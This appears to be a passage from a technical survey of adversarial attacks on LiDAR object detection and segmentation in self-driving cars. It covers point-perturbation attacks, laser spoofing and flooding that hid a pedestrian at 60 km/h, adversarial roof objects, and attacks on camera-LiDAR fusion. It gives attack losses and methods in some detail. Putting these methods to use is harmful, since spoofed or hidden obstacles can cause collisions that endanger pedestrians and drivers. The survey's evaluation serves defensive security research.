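With small, recomputed voxels, moving the points by up to 7 cm in the normal attack direction, which should have hurt SECOND, slightly improved its detection, while moving them in the opposite direction substantially reduced it. With 20 cm voxels and a 10 cm limit on movement, SECOND kept 89.6% of its original performance under the normal attack and 101.8% under the reversed one. Testing only the normal direction with small voxels would therefore have greatly overestimated SECOND's robustness.

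PointPillars gives the attacker more useful gradients. It computes features for each point before combining them, so points in the same pillar can receive different gradients. Its pillars are also normally 16 cm wide on KITTI, so more of the moved points stay in their original pillars, as the gradient calculation assumes. Zhang, Hou and Yuan also attribute the weakness of PointPillars to how its encoder combines local features.

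However, Chandorkar and colleagues found the opposite ranking with a different attack, which lowers the detector's confidence by reducing the class probability and the predicted overlap of the box. On nuScenes, moving points reduced AP for cars by 10.0% for PointPillars and 65.5% for the voxel-based CenterPoint, while adding points reduced it by 85.4% for PointPillars and 3.9% for CenterPoint. They argue that pillars smooth out small shifts because they combine points vertically, but that a few added points can easily distort a whole pillar.

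Both explanations are plausible, but neither can be general, because PointPillars was more vulnerable to moved points in the KITTI tests and to added points in the nuScenes tests. It lost 89% to moved points and at most 24% to added ones on KITTI, compared with 10% and 85% on nuScenes. The datasets, attacks and training all differed. *Hi-ALPS* (2025), which tests six LiDAR detectors with increasingly demanding perturbations, notes that a successful attack does not show whether the detector was weak or the attack was strong. The evidence so far does not support choosing either pillars or voxels for robustness.

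Chandorkar and colleagues also tested whether nearby objects are safer because they have more points. This was true for most attacks, but attacks that moved points affected objects within 20 m about as badly as distant ones.

### What a fixed beam allows

Limits on perturbation size come from work on images, where they are meant to keep the change invisible to people. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that this reason does not apply to LiDAR, because people do not look at point clouds. The altered scan should instead be one that the sensor could have recorded.

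Each laser pulse has a known direction, so a false or delayed echo can change a point's distance but cannot move it sideways. If neighbouring beams are 0.2° apart, the gap between them at 20 m is 20 m × tan(0.2°) ≈ 7 cm. An attack allowed to shift recorded points by up to 10 cm can therefore move a point sideways past the neighbouring beam, to a position its own beam could never produce. At 50 m the gap is about 17 cm, so a 10 cm sideways shift puts the point between two beams, where the sensor cannot record anything.

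The attacks on detectors in *LiDAR-SHIELD* limit how far each point moves but not in which direction. When a point moves in a random direction, the component along the beam averages half the total distance. Moving the altered points back onto their beams would therefore discard much of the change, and what remains might no longer fool the detector.

Further limits apply to added points. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023) requires each one to lie on a real beam and allows only one point per beam, because it considers a sensor mode that keeps only the strongest echo. A false point on an occupied beam must therefore replace the real one. Removing points fits the geometry most easily, since a beam can return no echo, but the attacker still has to suppress the right points.

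In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) built the beam constraint into the attack. They divided the view into wedges 1° wide and either deleted the points in selected wedges or shifted them along their beams. To choose the wedges, they computed how much each part of a car contributes to its detection. They did this by moving the points in 25 steps from a base point to their true positions and summing the gradients along the way. They then combined the results from many scenes into one map for all cars.

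With 20 wedges, the attack hid 96.6% of cars 5 to 8 m away in nuScenes, compared with 73% to 78% for simulated versions of earlier attacks aimed at the middle of the car. Deleting and shifting worked about equally well. A map computed on PointPillars also worked on SECOND, where 30 wedges hid 94.8% of cars in KITTI.

You et al. conclude that detectors rely on a small part of each object, but their attack can remove too much of an object to establish that. A car 1.8 m wide and directly ahead at 6.5 m spans only about 16°, so 20 wedges can cover all of it. Three wedges were enough to hide 97% of pedestrians, but a person half a metre wide spans just 3° at 10 m, so the detector may have missed pedestrians because they had no points left.

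### LiDAttack's search without gradients

The attacks above use gradients from the target or a similar model. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) needs only the detector's outputs. It adds a few points beside an object, using a search that combines a genetic algorithm with simulated annealing.

The search starts with 20 random sets of points. For each set, it builds a virtual solid object and simulates a LiDAR scan of it, so the points that reach the detector lie on plausible beams. While the detector still recognises the target, the score of a set is

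f = 1 − S

where S is the detector's confidence. Once the target disappears, the score also rewards points that are close to the target and to each other:

f = (1 − S) + α/(1 + d₁) + β/(1 + d₂)

Here d₁ is the Chamfer distance to the target, d₂ is the distance between the added points, and α and β are weights. If the detector reports the wrong class, S replaces 1 − S, because the attacker then wants high confidence.

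Sets with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The algorithm writes their coordinates as strings of bits, swaps parts of the strings between parents and randomly flips some bits. Simulated annealing then tries small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse set, which helps the search escape local optima. It accepts worse sets less often as a "temperature" setting falls. A full run has 1,000 generations, or about 20,000 evaluations, not counting the annealing steps.

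With ten added points, LiDAttack succeeded on 82% to 92% of KITTI cars against PointPillars, depending on how difficult the car was to detect, and on 55% to 89% against the more accurate PV-RCNN++. The success rate was stable when the added object moved by up to 1 m or turned by up to 10°, but dropped sharply at larger angles.

Later tests gave widely different results. *LiDAR-SHIELD* ran a version with 20 points and at most 1,000 queries per target, which caused the 25% relative loss of mAP on SECOND reported earlier. Chandorkar and colleagues found almost no effect on any detector. The results differ most for PointPillars on nuScenes, where Chen, Liao and colleagues report at least 86% success with ten points against cars, while Chandorkar and colleagues measured no loss of AP.

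Different measures explain part of the gap, because LiDAttack counts an attack as successful if a correct detection's confidence falls below the default threshold. But that can hardly account for the whole difference between 86% and zero. Differences in the search or its implementation are a more likely explanation. Chandorkar and colleagues tested only one black-box attack, so they go too far when they conclude that the detectors are robust to such attacks in general.

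### Attacks on the range view

An attacker can also treat the range view as an image and, as with a camera frame, search for the change within the budget ε that most increases the segmentation loss. Changing a pixel's distance value moves the point along its beam, so this attack fits the sensor's fixed beam directions better than moving points freely in 3D, but it still requires separate control over every beam. Many networks also take the x, y and z coordinates as extra channels, and an attack that changes these independently can produce a point whose coordinates don't match its distance.

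Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on LENet, a small range-view network, in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*. On SemanticPOSS, a dataset recorded on a campus, moving points in 3D and then converting the scan to a range view lowered LENet's mIoU from 52.7 to 44.4, while attacking the range view directly lowered it to 36.5. They attribute the difference to the conversion, which rounds points into cells and distorts the computed perturbation.

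The average again does not show how widely the results differ between classes. The direct attack reduced IoU from 78.7 to 41.7 for cars and from 42.2 to 1.6 for rubbish bins, but only from 76.5 to 67.1 for people.

*LiDAR-SHIELD* tested LENet on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point. It used PGD with an L∞ bound as the white-box attack and Square Attack as the black-box attack. Square Attack changes random square regions of the image and keeps each change that helps the attack.

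| Attack | Budget | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.1 | 43.9 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.3 | 38.3 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.5 | 34.7 |
| Square Attack, 1,000 queries | 0.3 | 19.5 |

In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Square Attack, a random search, lowered mIoU to 19.5 at a budget of 0.3, while PGD, a white-box attack, lowered it only to 38.3. An attacker with full access can run either attack, so the worst possible mIoU at that budget is at most 19.5. The PGD result is therefore only a lower bound on the risk, contrary to the paper's statement that white-box attacks "establish an upper bound on adversarial risk". Square Attack beat PGD even when PGD had a larger budget, which is a clear sign that the white-box attack was weak.

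The step size is one likely cause. PGD took 40 steps of ε/40 each, or 0.0075 when the budget ε is 0.3. A pixel changes by the full ε only if all 40 steps go in the same direction. If ten go the other way, the net change is 20 × 0.0075 = 0.15, half the budget. Square Attack normally changes values by the full ε from the start.

Small steps probably do not fully explain why PGD was weak. At a budget of 0.5, it still left an mIoU of 34.7, although its 40 steps of 0.0125 can change a pixel by 0.3 even if eight of them go the wrong way. The ordinary averaged loss may also have weakened the attack, as it does on camera images. Repeating the test with larger steps and a loss designed for segmentation would help separate the causes.

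The budgets are hard to interpret. A budget of 0.3 allows a change of 30 cm if it is in metres, but 3.6 m if it applies to standardised inputs with a standard deviation of 12 m. The L2 results are also hard to interpret. *LiDAR-SHIELD* reports mIoUs of 50.1, 46.9 and 41.7 at L2 budgets of 3, 6 and 9, the same figures that Gkillas and colleagues had published a year earlier. Their formula limits the change in each pixel separately to ε, while a true L2 budget limits the change over the whole image. A true L2 budget of 9, spread evenly over 64 × 1,024 pixels, would allow a change of only 0.035 per pixel.

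LENet is not unusually vulnerable. At the L2 budget of 6, the scores of two other range-view networks also fell, CENet's from 61.7 to 44.3 and FIDNet's from 60.8 to 44.1.

### Generating a new scan

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) generates a complete range view instead of altering a recorded one. Its diffusion model takes 50 steps to produce a scan that matches a given label map. In the second half of the process, each step also nudges the scan to raise CENet's segmentation loss. The strength of the nudge controls the attack, and no ε limits the change.

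At medium strength, the attack lowered CENet's mIoU by 46.8%. It also lowered the mIoU of RangeNet++, which was not used in the attack, by 40.1%. Bouras and colleagues compare these results with those of SegPGD, the segmentation attack described earlier, at a budget of 0.004. SegPGD did slightly more damage to CENet but lowered RangeNet++'s mIoU by only 21.7%, so they conclude that their scans can transfer better to other networks at similar realism.

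That advantage disappears at the next SegPGD budget tested, 0.016. SegPGD then lowered the two networks' mIoU by 91.6% and 60.0%, more than the medium-strength diffusion attack did in both cases, and its scans were slightly closer to real ones on the paper's measure of realism. However, the diffusion attack produces smoother images, without visible high-frequency noise.

The percentages also start from a very low base. Without an attack, CENet reached an mIoU of 9.2 on the generated scans, compared with 61.7 on real ones in *LiDAR-SHIELD*. The results for common classes are more informative. SegPGD at 0.016 reduced CENet's IoU for cars from 42.1 to almost zero. The diffusion attack's results may also include errors that are not the segmentation network's fault, because the correct labels come from the map given to the generator. If the nudges distort a car until it no longer looks like one,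 failing to label it as a car still counts as an error.

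## Which LiDAR attacks work on a real sensor?

The attacks in the previous section edit a scan after the sensor has recorded it. An attacker on the street has to change what the sensor measures, and researchers have tried laser spoofing and specially shaped objects. The physical evidence is much better for spoofing, which has hidden a pedestrian from the LiDAR of a car driving at 60 km/h. Researchers have tested shaped objects mostly on recorded scans and in simulators.

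### Why a LiDAR accepts false light

A LiDAR calculates the distance d to a surface from the time t between firing a pulse and receiving its echo:

d = c·t/2

Here c is the speed of light, and we divide by 2 because the pulse travels out and back. An echo from a car 15 m away arrives after 100 nanoseconds. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) points out that a basic sensor cannot distinguish a real echo from any other light that arrives while it is measuring. A false pulse therefore produces a point at the distance that corresponds to its arrival time.

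The first attack of this kind, in 2015, recorded the LiDAR's pulses and sent them back. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) explain in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that such a relay cannot create a point closer than the attacker's device, because the light has already travelled that far. In later attacks, the attacker predicts when the sensor will fire next, so the false light can arrive early enough to make an object appear right in front of the car. This works only if the sensor fires in a predictable pattern. Sato and colleagues call these later attacks white-box because the attacker must know that pattern, whereas Zhang and colleagues call laser attacks black-box.

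### Sixty points in place of two thousand

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, report an obstacle just in front of the car. In their laboratory, they could reliably inject about 60 points within a horizontal angle of 8°. At a distance of 6 m, that angle spans about 0.8 m, less than half the width of a car. A real car at that distance returns around 2,000 points.

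Injecting points without regard to the detector failed completely. The team replayed recorded spoofing patterns, placed them at 100 different angles and tried 100 random shapes, and Apollo reported no obstacle in any of these tests. They then used the detector's own outputs to choose the pattern. Apollo divides the road into a grid and gives each cell an objectness (the probability that it belongs to an obstacle) and a positiveness (the confidence of the detection). The attack minimises:

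L = Σ (1 − positiveness · objectness) · M

The sum runs over all cells, and M gives most weight to those near the place where the fake obstacle should appear. The optimiser can only change the pattern of 60 points as a whole, by rotating it around the sensor, sliding it nearer or farther, and stretching its height. This keeps the pattern close to what the laser had produced. A search from a single starting point often got stuck, so the team started it from many combinations of angle and distance.

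With 60 spoofed points, the attack created an obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead in about 75% of 300 scans. The scans all came from one 30-second drive, and Cao and colleagues added the points digitally. They also assumed full access to Apollo's model. The patterns kept working in over 75% of cases during the next 1.5 seconds of driving, but this test included only patterns that had succeeded on the first scan.

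The attack succeeded partly because Apollo's software grouped the spoofed points with real reflections from the ground. One fake obstacle made from 20 spoofed points contained 283 points when Apollo reported it. In Apollo's simulator, a fake obstacle made the car stop from 43 km/h within a second. That is a deceleration of about 12 m/s², which is harder than most road cars can brake, but the simulator had no physics engine to rule it out.

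### Imitating a car that something else hides

The optimised patterns were specific to Apollo. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* took 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0 and tested them on PointPillars and PointRCNN, and none worked. It then found an explanation for why 60 points could pass for a car, and that explanation applied to all three detectors.

A real car can have very few points because it is far away or because another object blocks most of the beams. Detectors have to recognise such cars, but they do not check whether the car is actually far away or hidden. The team took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved them to an open spot 5 to 8 m ahead. All three detectors still reported every car, and in 99.5% of cases their confidence changed by less than 10%. The same happened with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 m away. One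 set of 38 points, less than 5° wide, fooled all three detectors.

An attacker can therefore copy the points of a hidden car, or render them from a 3D model, without knowing anything about the neural network. With more than 60 points, these patterns succeeded in over 80% of scans on each detector. Success levelled off at around 85% above 80 points, so a stronger laser would have helped the attacker little. The large tests again injected the points digitally, and the physical tests were preliminary.

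The team saved versions of PointPillars and PointRCNN at different stages of training, and the attack worked more often on the more accurate versions. This fits the explanation, since a detector that gets better at finding half-hidden cars also becomes more likely to mistake imitations of them for real cars.

### Making real points disappear

Spoofing can also hide an object, as Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed in *You Can't See Me* (2022). A LiDAR sensor normally keeps the strongest echo of each pulse, and either the sensor or the driving software discards points very close to the sensor, where measurements are unreliable. The attacker sends a false echo that is stronger than the real one and appears to come from inside this discarded zone. The sensor keeps the false echo instead of the real one, and the filter for close points then deletes it, so neither point reaches the detector.

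This attack doesn't require a crafted pattern of false points, because each point only has to land somewhere in the discarded zone, but the sensor's firing pattern must be predictable. On the one sensor tested, the attack covered an angle of 45°. At distance r, the gap is 2r · sin(22.5°) wide, or about 7.7 m at 10 m, which is enough to hide a car or several pedestrians.

The team also attacked a car moving at 5 km/h and reported a 92.7% success rate, counting an attack as successful if it removed 90% of the target's points. Removing 90% may not be enough to hide the target. In another team's later road tests, at least 95% of a pedestrian's points apparently had to disappear before the detector missed the person completely.

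### Sensors that vary their pulses

Almost all of this work used a single LiDAR model, which fires in a simple, repeating pattern. Sato and colleagues' 2023 study measured spoofing on nine models, six of them newer-generation. Many newer sensors randomise the timing of their pulses. Some also add a pulse signature (or fingerprint), such as a varying gap between two pulses, and accept only echoes that match it. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another.

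Attacks on the old standard sensor had become much stronger and no longer needed the detector to mistake 60 points for a car. Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points over an angle of more than 80°, enough to draw a complete car or person. Each point was off by about 10 cm within a scan, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 cm between scans. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes another attack, PLA-LiDAR, that injected thousands of points in a chosen shape and location.

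But of the seven sensors in the injection tests, the attacker could draw a chosen shape only on the old standard one. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. The newer ones use random timing or signatures, which made it practically impossible to predict the next pulse.

Random timing scatters the false points along their beams but does not block the false light. Sato and colleagues measured the scatter for each sensor and simulated its effect on a fake car in KITTI scans. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against five detectors.

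| Scatter (standard deviation) | PointPillars | SECOND | Part-A² | 3DSSD | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 80 | 93 | 97 |
| 1.5 m | 2 | 54 | 41 | 7 | 24 |
| 7.5 m | 0 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| 26 m | 39 | 35 | 21 | 30 | 17 |
| 33 m | 47 | 38 | 21 | 28 | 23 |
| 110 m | 60 | 21 | 20 | 8 | 43 |

Even a little randomness made the attack much less successful. Sato and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should randomise as strongly as possible, but their results do not support this for every detector. Against PointPillars, the attack's success rate rose from zero at 7.5 m of scatter to 60% at 110 m. This may be partly because the scoring rule counted any predicted box that touched the intended area, even slightly. Stray boxes among the scattered points could therefore count as successes even if the detector had not detected anything like the planned car.

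The training data made an even larger difference. PointPillars trained on nuScenes reported the fake car in 100% of cases at every level of scatter, compared with an average of 16% when trained on Waymo data and 10% for the version used in Apollo. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from only ten points, which made it easy to fool by adding false points but hard to fool by removing real ones. The Waymo and Apollo versions were harder to fool with added points and easier to fool with removed ones.

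Pulse signatures had a similarly uneven effect, reducing the success of hiding attacks far more than that of appearing attacks. On the one sensor with signatures in this study, only 113 false points got through. In the simulation, limiting the attacker to 100 points chosen at random from a car reduced the success of appearing attacks by only 3% on average, because 100 points are enough for most detectors to detect a car. That estimate favours the attacker, since it assumes that the points land where the attacker wants them, while the 113 points came from pulses fired at random. Hiding a car requires removing nearly all of its points, and signatures reduced the success of hiding attacks by 63% on average compared with the old sensor.

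### Flooding the sensor

The removal attack from 2022 also fails on the newer sensors, because it depends on predicting their pulses. Sato and colleagues replaced it with a cruder method that floods the sensor with false pulses, so that one arrives during nearly every measurement. The real points then jump to random distances or vanish. In an outdoor test, five cars in front of the sensor disappeared from the output of Apollo's version of PointPillars in all 100 scans, which covered just over ten seconds.

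Flooding worked on sensors with random timing, although they were harder to attack than the old model. One of them lost only 28 points, but the team had no laser of the right wavelength, so this result does not measure the sensor's protection. The sensor with pulse signatures resisted much better. In simulated drives towards a stationary car at 40 km/h, an attack that began 20 m from the car caused a collision in all ten trials with a randomised sensor and in none with the sensor that used signatures. Up to 32% of attacks on single scans from the sensor with signatures had succeeded, so failing to detect the car in occasional scans was not enough to cause a crash.

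A later attack overcame much of that protection. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) concentrated the false pulses on the part of each scan that contains the target, where there were then enough pulses for some to match the signature by chance. Ordinary flooding had removed at most about 20% of the points from two sensors with signatures. Within an angle 20° wide and 16° high, the concentrated attack removed 96% from one and 100% from the other. In a test with stationary vehicles, a car 12 m away went undetected 98% of the time over 15 seconds. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC*, published in October 2026, still lists such adaptive attacks as effective against sensors with timing signatures.

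### A car at 60 km/h

The 2025 study also showed that an attacker can keep a laser on the LiDAR of a moving car, which answers an old objection to these attacks. On a private road, a human driver approached a pedestrian standing beside the lane while a roadside device automatically tracked the car from up to 110 m away. The table gives the percentage of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The columns for scans under attack show results at 60 km/h.

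| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing, no attack | Random timing, attack | Signatures, no attack | Signatures, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |

The result for the sensor with random timing is convincing. The car needs about 20 m to brake to a stop from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian in 96% of scans under attack, compared with none without the attack. The attack also did not weaken as the car went faster.

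For the sensor with signatures, the evidence is strong only at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian in 50% of scans under attack and 51% of scans without one, so the reported success rate of 50% shows no effect. Within 10 m, it missed the pedestrian less often under attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at close range to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses and then did not fire. They expect better equipment to fix this but have not yet shown that it does.

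They also attacked a small vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, another open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h under attack. In a second test, at up to 15 km/h, the attack made the vehicle stop for a wall that did not exist. These are the most direct demonstrations so far, but the vehicle had an older LiDAR without random timing or signatures, and it found obstacles by grouping nearby points, not with a neural network.

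*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) nevertheless describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because the attacker must aim precisely, synchronise with the sensor and keep the laser on it. Flooding largely removes the need to synchronise, and the tests at 60 km/h show that a machine can do the aiming. Those tests took place on a flat, straight road, though, and the attackers knew the LiDAR's height in advance. Neither study tested the proprietary sensors on robotaxis such as Waymo's.

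Appearing attacks are less likely to work. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses false points to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, says its method may be limited on LiDARs with random timing or signatures. Yet Zhang and colleagues' *ATLAS* benchmark (2026) assumes an attacker who can inject thousands of points to form objects, using only the published scan pattern. Its injected objects are therefore realistic for older sensors, but probably not for most newer ones.

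Flooding is also conspicuous. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting scan as nearly random noise, from which software cannot recover the original scene using the points alone. A vehicle could not locate the pedestrian in such a scan, but Sato and colleagues argue in their 2025 study that the noise should be easy to recognise, so the vehicle could at least slow down.

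### Shaping an object to hide a car

An adversarial object needs no laser, aiming or timing. The attacker puts it on the roof of a car, and its shape changes the points that the LiDAR records there. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, write the search for such a shape as:

minimise over M: Σ_P L( f, G(P, M, t) ) + λ · φ(M)

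M is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and t is its position on the car. For each recorded scan P, the function G computes which laser beams would hit the mesh and where, and adds those points to the scan. The detector f then processes the result. The loss L is summed over many scans because the shape has to work for many cars.

The loss that Cheng and colleagues use by default is:

L = Σ IoU(B, B_true) · s

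The sum runs over the detector's candidate boxes B for the car, B_true is the correct box, and s is the raw score for the class "car". The optimiser can lower L by reducing the score or by making the box overlap the car less. The last term keeps the surface smooth:

φ(M) = Σ_i ‖v_i − (mean of the neighbours of v_i)‖²

Each v_i is a corner of the mesh. The penalty grows with a corner's distance from the average of its neighbours, so a sharp spike adds much more than a corner on a gently curved surface. The weight λ sets how much smoothness matters. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness is a weak proxy for whether someone could make and mount the object.

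In LiDAR-Adv (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues optimised objects to escape Apollo's LiDAR detection and 3D-printed some of them for physical tests. In 2020, Tu, Ren and colleagues put a single optimised mesh on the roofs of cars and found that it could hide the cars from LiDAR detectors. Cheng and colleagues used this method, which they call PhyAdv, as their baseline.

### What a plain sphere does

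Any large object on a roof changes the scan, even if its shape isn't optimised, so Cheng and colleagues also tested the search's starting shape, a slightly flattened sphere at least 0.7 m wide and 0.5 m high. The table gives the percentage of mAP that each detector lost on KITTI. The first number in each cell is for 3D boxes and the second is for the same boxes seen from above, both with an IoU threshold of 0.7.

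| Detector | Plain sphere | PhyAdv mesh | Cheng and colleagues' mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 26.3 / 7.1 | 36.3 / 12.2 | 44.3 / 23.6 |
| PointRCNN | 15.3 / 10.2 | 22.4 / 15.5 | 37.3 / 26.7 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5 / 6.5 | 7.0 / 2.3 | 30.7 / 8.6 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2 / 1.2 | 21.5 / 13.1 | 29.8 / 15.0 |
| SECOND | 9.6 / 1.3 | 12.7 / 3.3 | 17.2 / 7.8 |

On PointPillars, the sphere alone caused more than half of the drop in 3D detection accuracy seen with the optimised shape. On PV-RCNN, PhyAdv did only a third as much damage as the sphere. The PhyAdv search starts from that sphere, so optimising the shape weakened the attack. The loss function may be one reason. PV-RCNN first proposes boxes and then refines them, and earlier work usually aimed the loss at the proposals, so a mesh can make the proposals worse without affecting the final boxes in the same way.

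An attacker without access to the detector gains even less from optimisation. Cheng and colleagues computed meshes on one detector and kept only the changes that also lowered the score of a second one. PointPillars lost about 26% of its 3D mAP to meshes computed on Voxel R-CNN, the same as it lost to the sphere, and up to 47% to meshes computed on PointRCNN. But meshes computed on PointPillars were no better than the sphere against Voxel R-CNN.

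### Hidden cars or badly fitted boxes?

All the KITTI losses are smaller when measured from above, probably because an object on the roof makes the predicted box taller. Suppose a car is 1.5 m high and the detector makes its box 0.5 m taller to include the object. If the footprints of the predicted and true boxes have the same area and overlap with an IoU of 0.9, the box easily counts as correct from above. In 3D, the extra height lowers the IoU to about 0.68, just under the threshold, so the car counts as missed.

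This error would hardly affect a planner, which mainly needs the car's position on the road. PV-RCNN lost 30.7% in 3D but only 8.6% in the overhead view, so most of its apparent failures may be boxes that were in the right place but fitted badly. The overhead figures are a better guide to hidden cars, but a box that is shifted or too long can fail that test too. A count of cars with no overlapping box would show how many were hidden.

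The pattern changed when the team moved the meshes to scans from the CARLA simulator. For most detectors, the losses in bird's-eye view were nearly as large as those in 3D, so taller boxes cannot explain them. But optimising the shape made little difference except against PointRCNN, which lost 48.3% of its 3D mAP to the sphere and 61.9% to the optimised mesh. The corresponding losses were 41.2% and 40.5% for PV-RCNN, 32.0% and 31.9% for Voxel R-CNN, and 47.0% and 46.0% for SECOND.

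The sphere caused a loss in SECOND's bird's-eye-view detection of 1.3% on KITTI and 43.9% in CARLA. The reasons for this more than 30-fold difference probably wouldn't apply on a road. The detectors were trained on KITTI's real scans, and they may be so unsure about simulated cars that any odd object makes them miss the car. In a further test that supports this, adding random noise to the simulated scans improved PointPillars' detection of ordinary cars in three of four driving scenarios. When another car cut in, for example, its mAP rose from 0.61 to 0.73. Noise normally makes detection harder, so the clean simulated scans were probably less familiar to PointPillars than the noisy ones.

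Those scenarios also give the best evidence that shape can matter. When another car cut in, PointPillars' mAP was 0.61 with nothing on the roof, 0.58 with the sphere, 0.55 with PhyAdv and 0.36 with Cheng and colleagues' mesh. With noise, the sphere did far more damage (mAP 0.41), but the mesh still did more (0.17). So an optimised shape can clearly do more damage than a sphere on PointPillars, which was also the detector that lost the most on KITTI.

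In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues set reflectivity, the strength of each echo, to zero everywhere to isolate the effect of shape. Most detectors use reflectivity along with the position of each point. A real object's material would affect the strength of its echoes, which could help or hinder the attack. Reflectivity values also differ between LiDAR models, so a result from one sensor may not carry over to another.

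Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed one of their objects, put it on a small car in front of a real LiDAR, and report that the attack worked. This was a demonstration, and they left physical tests out of their formal evaluation. They report no success rate over different distances and angles, and no comparison with a printed sphere.

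## Does combining camera and LiDAR stop these attacks?

Most of the attacks described so far target one sensor, but self-driving cars usually combine several. Combining camera and LiDAR data, called sensor fusion, blocks some simple attacks almost completely. It protects much less against an attacker who plans for it, and its protection depends on at what stage the software combines the data and how heavily it relies on each sensor.

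### Where the data come together

The software can combine raw data, learned features or finished detections. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, describe a scheme that works on nearly raw data. The software knows how the camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other, so it can calculate the pixel (u, v) at which each LiDAR point appears in the image. It then attaches the visual features f from that pixel to the point:

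(x, y, z) → (x, y, z, f(u, v))

A 3D detector processes these extended points. In feature fusion, separate networks turn the image and the scan into feature maps, and further layers then merge the maps. BEVFusion, a widely used model, merges them in a bird's-eye view.

In detection fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the software compares their results. Khan and colleagues give a typical matching rule:

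IoU( Proj(b_L), b_C ) > τ

Here b_L is a 3D box from the LiDAR detector, Proj projects it onto the image, and b_C is a 2D box from the camera detector. If the overlap exceeds the threshold τ, the software treats the two boxes as one object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that hand-written rules like this are easier to debug and let engineers add safety rules, while learned fusion can combine the data more deeply and may be more accurate.

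*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also describes cascades, in which one sensor's detections guide the processing of the other's data. In a common version, a LiDAR network searches only the regions marked by the camera detector's boxes, so it can't find a car that the camera detector missed.

### The case for two sensors

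A sticker barely changes a LiDAR scan, and most research on laser spoofing has not altered the camera image, so an attacker would have to fool both sensors at once. Cao and colleagues reason that as long as one sensor is unaffected, some fusion algorithm could in principle use it to correct the result. But that algorithm would have to know which sensor to trust, and with only two sensors, there is no majority when they disagree.

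Suppose the camera and LiDAR detectors each independently miss 5% of pedestrians, and the camera detector reports a nonexistent pedestrian at a given spot 1% of the time. The table compares two simple rules.

| Case | Report if either detects | Report only if both detect |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian missed, no attack | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Pedestrian missed, camera attacked | 5% | 100% |
| Phantom reported, LiDAR attacked | 100% | 1% |

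A system that accepts an object detected by either sensor resists hiding attacks but accepts every phantom. A system that requires both sensors to detect the object rejects phantoms that appear to only one sensor, but misses real objects hidden from either. Learned fusion instead uses weights learned from training data, which rarely include readings from a sensor under deliberate attack. The case for fusion therefore depends on the sensors failing independently and the software weighing them sensibly when they disagree.

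Combining camera and LiDAR can protect against simple attacks. Hallyburton and colleagues repeated an attack that copies the LiDAR points of a partly hidden car and places them on open road. It often fooled detectors that used LiDAR alone, but its success rate was below 1% on some fusion models, which use both sensors. The false points had no matching car in the camera image, so the fusion models could reject them.

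### One object that both sensors miss

Camera and LiDAR can fail together, because changing an object's shape alters both its LiDAR points and its appearance in the image. Cao and colleagues used this in MSF-ADV, which they describe as the first attack on camera-LiDAR fusion to target both sensors at once. The attack starts with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moves the corners of its surface until the fused system no longer detects it.

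The search needs gradients from both sensors, so the team built differentiable simulations of the camera image and the LiDAR scan. LiDAR software also groups points into grid cells, and the yes-or-no test of whether a point is inside a cell gives no useful gradient. They replaced that test with a smooth approximation.

With full access to the models, MSF-ADV succeeded in more than 91% of cases against the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware. The tests covered three types of object, each in 100 KITTI scenes. Objects computed for one fusion algorithm fooled another about 75% of the time. In Apollo's simulated drives, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

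The physical evidence is more limited. A LiDAR mounted on a car failed to detect a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but this test did not include a camera. The test with both sensors used a miniature setup, and the object went undetected at 85% to 90% of 20 positions.

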